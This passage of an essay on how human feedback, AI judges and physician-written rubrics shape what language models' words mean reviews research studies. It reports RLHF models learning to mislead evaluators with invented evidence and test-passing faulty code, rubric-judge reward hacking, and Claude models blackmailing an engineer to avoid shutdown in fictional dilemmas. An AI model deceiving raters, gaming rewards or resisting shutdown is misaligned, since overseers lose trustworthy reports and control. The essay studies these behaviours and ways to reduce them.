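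Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for something similar in language models. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

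The models weren't trained on these people's verdicts. For the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on earlier judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming task, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because participants in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

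| Task and reward | Participants' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Participants approved of more outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were correct barely more often. With the first reward, participants' judgments were less accurate than chance. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before RLHF, so they hadn't become lazy. The tuned models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less when defending wrong answers. Their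 faulty programs were harder to read and passed the participants' tests more often. One passed every test that a participant wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untuned model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58% of them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

### The story that the reward model never saw

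A follow-up by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, gives a reason to doubt whether these results show that training on human preferences selects for persuasion at the expense of truth. They inspected the code for the reading task and found that both reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, it did not contain enough to settle the answer. After training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

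Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with general preferences, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full passage seems to explain most of the improvement. But even with the cut passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model.

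They did not re-run the other reward model or the programming task, where they found about a third of the problems had been cut short, and they did not repeat the study with people. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original set-up greatly exaggerated the effect. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing passage was part of the design, because people in a hurry can't check long documents either. This is partly right, since a rater who skims a report is not much better informed than a reward model that never received it, but a rater with three minutes can still read some of the passage.

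The flaw makes the experiment more useful for the question of meaning. If someone had rewritten the end of a story so that the other answer became correct, but left the question, the answers and the argument alone, every reward in the original set-up would have been the same. The rewards therefore could not have selected states for tracking what happened in the story, however good the people who supplied the preference data were. In the repaired version, the reward model could compare an answer with the story, and training made the answers more accurate, although the reward still came from ordinary people's preferences. So fallible preferences can select for correctness, as long as the facts can affect the reward.

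### Truth and what raters take to be true

Bad ratings pose little problem for theories on which pretraining supplies reference. A model that has joined a communication chain can say many false things about Slovenia and still refer to it, as Lucy could with Peano, and wrong ratings only lead it to say more false things. The same applies if the raters are a link in the chain.

The function view is more exposed, because it makes content depend on why training kept a state. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons and the raters get 50 of them wrong. If these are random slips, no state in the model can predict which 50 they will be. The best the reward model can do is to follow the truth with 95% confidence, which gives an average loss of

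−0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 ≈ 0.199,

down from 0.693 at the start. A state that tracks the truth does as well as any state could.

Now suppose the 50 errors are popular misconceptions that nearly all the raters share. Tracking the truth still gives a loss of about 0.199, but a state that tracks what the raters believe can predict all 1,000 choices and bring the loss close to zero. Tracking the truth would achieve about 71% of the possible improvement, and the remaining 29% requires reproducing the raters' mistakes. A model can probably learn these mistakes in pretraining, since such mistakes are common in the text.

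A model might respond by tracking the truth and learning 50 exceptions, or by tracking opinion throughout. Researchers could test this with questions that the raters never judged, where most people are mistaken but the model's training text contains the right answer. Tuning would have strengthened states that track the truth if it moved the model towards the right answers, and states that track opinion if it moved the model towards the popular mistakes.

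When raters are never wrong, training can select for truth and not only for what they judge to be true. The argument against this is that ratings seem to depend only on raters' beliefs. If Slovenia moved its capital and the raters did not hear of it, their ratings would stay the same, whereas if they changed their minds and the capital stayed put, their ratings would change. But flies keep a frog alive only by putting nutrients into its blood, and it does not follow that the frog's states are about its blood and not about flies. An explanation of why a state survived can include an earlier cause as well as the last one, if the earlier cause reliably brought about the last. Raters reward "Ljubljana" because they believe the city is Slovenia's capital, and they believe this because it is the capital.

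That answer works only where the raters' beliefs depend on the facts. Where raters share a misconception, no fact about the subject explains the reward, so training could have selected only for their opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière already limit their claim to subjects on which preference tuning emphasised accuracy. They seem to need to limit it further, to subjects on which raters can usually tell what is accurate.

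A state selected to track opinion would still be connected to the world, because people's beliefs are part of the world, but it would be connected to the wrong part. If its function were to track what raters believe Slovenia's capital is, a model that repeated their mistake would be working properly, and the function view would not count the mistake as misrepresentation. The model would misrepresent something only if it got the raters' beliefs wrong.

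### False alarms and false rewards

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a representation need not be accurate very often. An animal that watches for predators should put up with many false alarms, since one missed predator could kill it. Suppose a bird takes flight twenty times for every hawk that appears. Its alarm is wrong 95% of the time, and it loses a minute of feeding with each false alarm. Birds still have this alarm because it helped them escape on the few occasions when there was a hawk, so the alarm state is about hawks. Similarly, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, a model that sometimes makes things up can have states about the world, if training selected those states for carrying information about it.

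This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a model's own mistakes show that its words are about nothing, but it does not solve the problem of mistaken raters, because their errors are in the selection process itself. The bird makes mistakes about hawks, but the process that selected its alarm does not depend on anyone's opinion about hawks, since a bird that stays put when a real hawk comes gets caught.

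The dog that finds explosives is a closer comparison, because its handler decides when it gets a treat. If she sometimes rewards it beside the wrong suitcase by accident, it will learn more slowly, but it will still learn to find explosives. Now suppose her instructor has wrongly taught her that marzipan is an explosive, so she also rewards the dog whenever it sits beside marzipan. It will learn to find both. When it later sits beside a suitcase of marzipan, the handler will be wrong about what is inside, but the dog will have done what its training selected it to do. As long as she keeps rewarding it for marzipan, this will not be a false alarm by the dog, however often she also rewards it for finding real explosives.

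The reply from animals works better when the reward depends partly on something other than opinion. The islander who tried both rope recipes before tapping could misjudge which rope had held, but she would usually have realized her mistake if one had snapped in her hands. A rater who only reads the recipes has no such test, and her colleagues won't correct her if everyone she knows has the same wrong idea about coconut husk.

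## Human rules applied by an AI judge

A developer worried about hurried or mistaken raters can instead have a few people write down what makes an answer good. A language model, called the judge, then decides which answers fit their description. Using a judge is cheap and avoids rater fatigue, but people with first-hand experience of the subject, such as cooking or medicine, no longer look at the answers.

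Written rules seem to pass on meaning better than a rater's wordless clicks, because the person who writes a rule puts what they mean into words. This holds only if the AI judge understands those words as the writer did.

### How Constitutional AI works

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described the method that made this approach well known. They wanted to train a model to be helpful and harmless without asking raters which answers were harmful. Apart from a few worked examples, their instructions about harm were two sets of sixteen short principles, one for each stage of training.

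The researchers began with a model that raters had tuned only to be helpful. When someone asked it how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers told the model to point out what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against hacking. They repeated these two steps four times for each request, choosing a principle at random each time, and trained a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

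In the second stage, the resulting model gave two answers to each request. A separate model, the judge, received the conversation, one principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. One principle told it to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers then took the probabilities that the judge gave to the two letters and scaled them to add up to 1. If the judge gave A 0.3 and B 0.1, the target for A would be 0.75. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model's loss is

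−0.75 log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.25 log σ(r_B − r_A),

which is lowest when A leads by log 3, or about 1.1 points. The reward model thus learns how strongly the judge favoured A, which one click from a rater could not tell it.

The reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so the judge supplied 57% of the data. The reinforcement learning step was the usual one. People who compared the finished models found the new one less harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm. The comparison favoured the new method somewhat, because these people were told to prefer answers that were not evasive, while the people who gave the older judgements had probably favoured evasive answers.

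Both sets of principles fit on a few pages and don't specify what a wise and friendly person would say about wifi or anthrax. The judge had to infer that from what it had learned about how people use "wise" and "friendly". Bai and colleagues accept this, since they describe the method as distilling "LM interpretations of a set of principles". In the basic version of the second stage, the judge was a purely pretrained model, so no rater had influenced how it interpreted these words.

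People who write a rule can still notice a misreading and correct it. Some models trained for too long began telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to hostile requests, and others became too harsh. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### What physicians wrote for HealthBench

The standards in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, are much more specific. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 262 physicians were involved. The physicians wrote most of the criteria to fit a single conversation each. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries, used 3,474 of the HealthBench questions, which came with 41,180 criteria, typically 12 per question.

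Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is

points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available,

so a single answer can score below zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example in which a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding after treatment. An answer earns 10 points for telling her to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs her to emergency help. The answer they tested mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell her to call anyone, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, a score of −0.12. One opening sentence about calling for help would have raised the score to 17/25, or 0.68.

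OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 does the grading. It receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and marks the criterion as "met" or "not met". OpenAI checked these verdicts against 60,896 judgements by physicians using macro F1, which averages a grader's performance on the two verdicts so that a high score requires doing well on both. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would usually agree with them but would score only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709.

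According to Borgohain and Mariathas, this is about as well as physicians agree with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the test for Japan, reports a slightly less favourable result from a smaller check. On 52 conversations, AI graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. OpenAI's comparison also covered only 34 criteria that many conversations share, not the thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations.

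An AI judge can agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still understand a criterion differently. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% would include any differences in how individual physicians interpreted particular criteria, so these figures can't show how far even the physicians agreed on what the criteria meant.

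### From marking scheme to reward

A marking scheme becomes a reward if a developer trains a model to score well on it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the simplest version as

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j,

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. They got better results by showing the judge all the criteria and asking for a single mark out of ten. Using this second version, they trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others, which they marked with the physicians' criteria.

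| What the judge had during training | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| No criteria | 23.9% |
| Criteria written by a model without help | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a model from ideal answers | 35.9% |

Criteria that a model wrote without help produced about three-quarters of the improvement that the physicians' criteria did. Models had apparently already learned much of what the physicians wanted, and it only needed to be spelled out. When a model had good answers to work from, it could write criteria that worked as well as the physicians'.

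Later researchers have trained on the physicians' criteria in other ways. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of the conversations for training, with an open model from Alibaba as the main judge. *RubricsTree* (2026) used the part of HealthBench whose criteria physicians strongly agreed on.

AI judges do not always apply criteria correctly. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give high marks on a criterion to answers that lack the information it requires. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that after training, judges given the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. The pattern also appeared on HealthBench, but was weaker. A model can therefore satisfy the words of a criterion without giving the kind of answer its author meant to describe.

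### Where feedback comes from in 2026

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human preferences, criteria applied by an AI judge, and automatic checks as sources of reward. An automatic check might compare a mathematics answer with a known solution. For code, a program can run tests instead of relying on a rater's reading of the code, though somebody still has to choose the tests.

It is unclear how much feedback comes from people and how much from AI. Lambert, writing in September 2026, describes AI feedback as a default method but gives no shares, and knows of no study of the balance between the two across a broad range of subjects. A human comparison costs at least about a dollar and an AI one less than a cent, so AI judgements are probably far more numerous. Human judgements are still used, though. NVIDIA has trained models on a mixture of the two, and some researchers send difficult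 cases to people and the rest to a model.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. If the judge misreads a rule the same way every time, more comparisons will therefore not remove the error, just as they would not remove a misconception that raters share.

### Feedback, or text by a longer route

Suppose a physician who has seen patients bleed writes that an answer must begin by telling the user to call for help. Her sentence goes to the judge, whose verdict becomes part of a number. In training of the kind that Gunjal and colleagues describe, the model being trained receives only that number. Her meaning reaches the judge as text, and from there the process is the same as for any other rating.

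One view is that rules applied by an AI judge are still human feedback, only less direct. AI judges learned language from people's writing, and most have also been tuned on human ratings. Ordinary RLHF already uses a stand-in for the rater, a reward model trained on ratings, which *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls a "user simulator". If a reward model can preserve what a person knows, written rules applied by a judge presumably could too.

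This view is plausible for specific criteria. If fluids were useless for such patients, the physician would not have given 7 points for mentioning them, the rewards would have been different, and training might have kept different states. The judge can preserve this link between the effects of fluids and the rewards without any information about those effects, because it only has to detect whether an answer mentions fluids. On a theory like Coelho Mollo and Millière's, the physician would then help select the model's states even though she never saw its answers.

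The view is less plausible for a word like "ethical". The judge in the basic version of Constitutional AI had learned that word only from text and a few examples. If training on text can't connect a model's words to anything, it is hard to see how such a judge could supply the connection. If it can, the model being trained probably had the connection already.

The opposing view is that each added link may replace the author's sense of a word with the judge's. Suppose a rater uses "rude" only for insults, more narrowly than most people do. If she compares answers herself, she will accept brusque ones, and her choices will show what she means, as the swappers' choices did with "cat". But if she writes the rule "The answer must not be rude", her wording won't show that she uses the word differently, and the judge will probably mark brusque answers down. She could add a definition, but it would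 explain the word with other words that the judge also has to interpret, as in Harnad's Chinese dictionary.

If someone writing a rule intends to use "rude" as other people do, then on Kripke's picture an AI judge that misses her private sense of the word may follow her intention better than she does. Missing that sense is more serious when the writer has deliberately given a word a special meaning, as lawyers and doctors often do. In Coyne's terms, a judge that is supposed to extend its designers' judgements would then be replacing them with its own.

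Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge trained to score answers using the median of several leading models' scores for each criterion. A median removes an error made by one model, but not a misreading that most of them share, and models trained on similar text may share quite a few.

### Whether models follow the definitions they receive

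In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) of the California Institute of Technology tested whether models that label text use the definition people give them or one they have already learned. In one example, a player in an online game tells another "you are awful at this". The remark may be toxic by the game's standards, but it is not hate speech, because it does not target a protected group.

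*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested nine models on five main collections of messages that people had already labelled, each with its own definition of what counted as toxic, hateful or offensive. Each model labelled 1,000 messages from each collection, first given only the name of the category and then given more information, such as the definition or some labelled examples.

The researchers also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close its explanation was to the official definition. They added a sixth collection, which gave 54 pairs of a model and a collection. Within a collection, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately (a partial correlation of 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.62). Accuracy did not rise in the same way with any of three measures of how well a model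 had memorised the messages.

Giving a model the right definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Definitions, examples and other improvements to the prompt corrected 34.8% of the labels that models got wrong at first, but only 20.8% of those in which the model had reported more than 90% confidence.

Yet definitions did affect how the models applied the label. When given a narrow definition from another collection, models applied it too rarely, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With broad definitions they applied it too often, by 9 to 13 points. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it did not indicate that the definition was wrong for the task. One of the wrong definitions produced slightly higher accuracy than the right ones, at 82.6%.

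These models seem to have used both the definition they were given and what they had already learned. The text of the definition changed their verdicts, as the defence of indirect human feedback requires, but their earlier learning limited how far it could do so. The study has some weaknesses as evidence about judges in training. Casanova and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational, and that they can't tell which stage of training gave a model its concept, because all nine models had already had instruction tuning. The models, which include GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama 3, are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026. Some of the apparent mistakes may be cases where the human labellers departed from their own definition.

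The study also measured how models apply a word, which is different from what the word refers to. Lucy referred to Peano even though she was wrong about him, so a judge with a poor grasp of toxicity may still be judging toxicity, even if it does so badly. On theories that explain reference by a word's history, the misreadings need not break the connection between the word and what it refers to. They matter more on the function view, because a judge that consistently misapplies "toxic" would reward a model for tracking whatever the judge counts as toxic.

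### Approval and explanation

People can also write down their reasons and have a model learn from those, without a judge turning them into a score. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training text for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The version of Claude Sonnet 4 that the researchers started from misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three tests of this kind.

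They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI in similar dilemmas, keeping only those in which an AI judge found it had done nothing wrong. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Selecting examples by their scores from Anthropic's RLHF reward model worked even less well. But when the examples also showed the AI giving ethical reasons for its actions, the rate fell to about 3%.

In another set of examples, which looked much less like the test, a user faced an ethical problem and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and act) and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

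This suggests that an explanation can pass on something that approval leaves out. The rater who preferred the bread test for hot oil left no record of her reason. An example that only shows an AI declining to blackmail someone also lacks the reason, so it fits many rules, including one about blackmail alone. Adding the reason excludes some of those rules, which might be why the training carried over to new situations. But the comparison doesn't test this cleanly, because the examples with reasons may have been better in other ways too, and in most of these experiments the model learned from selected texts, not directly from ratings.

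The reasons also came from people only indirectly. Anthropic's staff were responsible for the constitution, but Claude wrote the advice and then revised it to fit the relevant part of it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, misbehaviour rose to 19%. The successful training therefore depended on how a model interpreted a human text, as Constitutional AI had in 2022.

Kutasov and colleagues measured a model's behaviour and factual recall, not what its words stand for, so their results are compatible with any of the theories of reference. The results do suggest that text conveys people's reasons better than approval does. But a model can learn from an explanation of why blackmail is wrong only if it can already use the word "blackmail" to some extent, so such explanations are unlikely to be what first connects its words to things.
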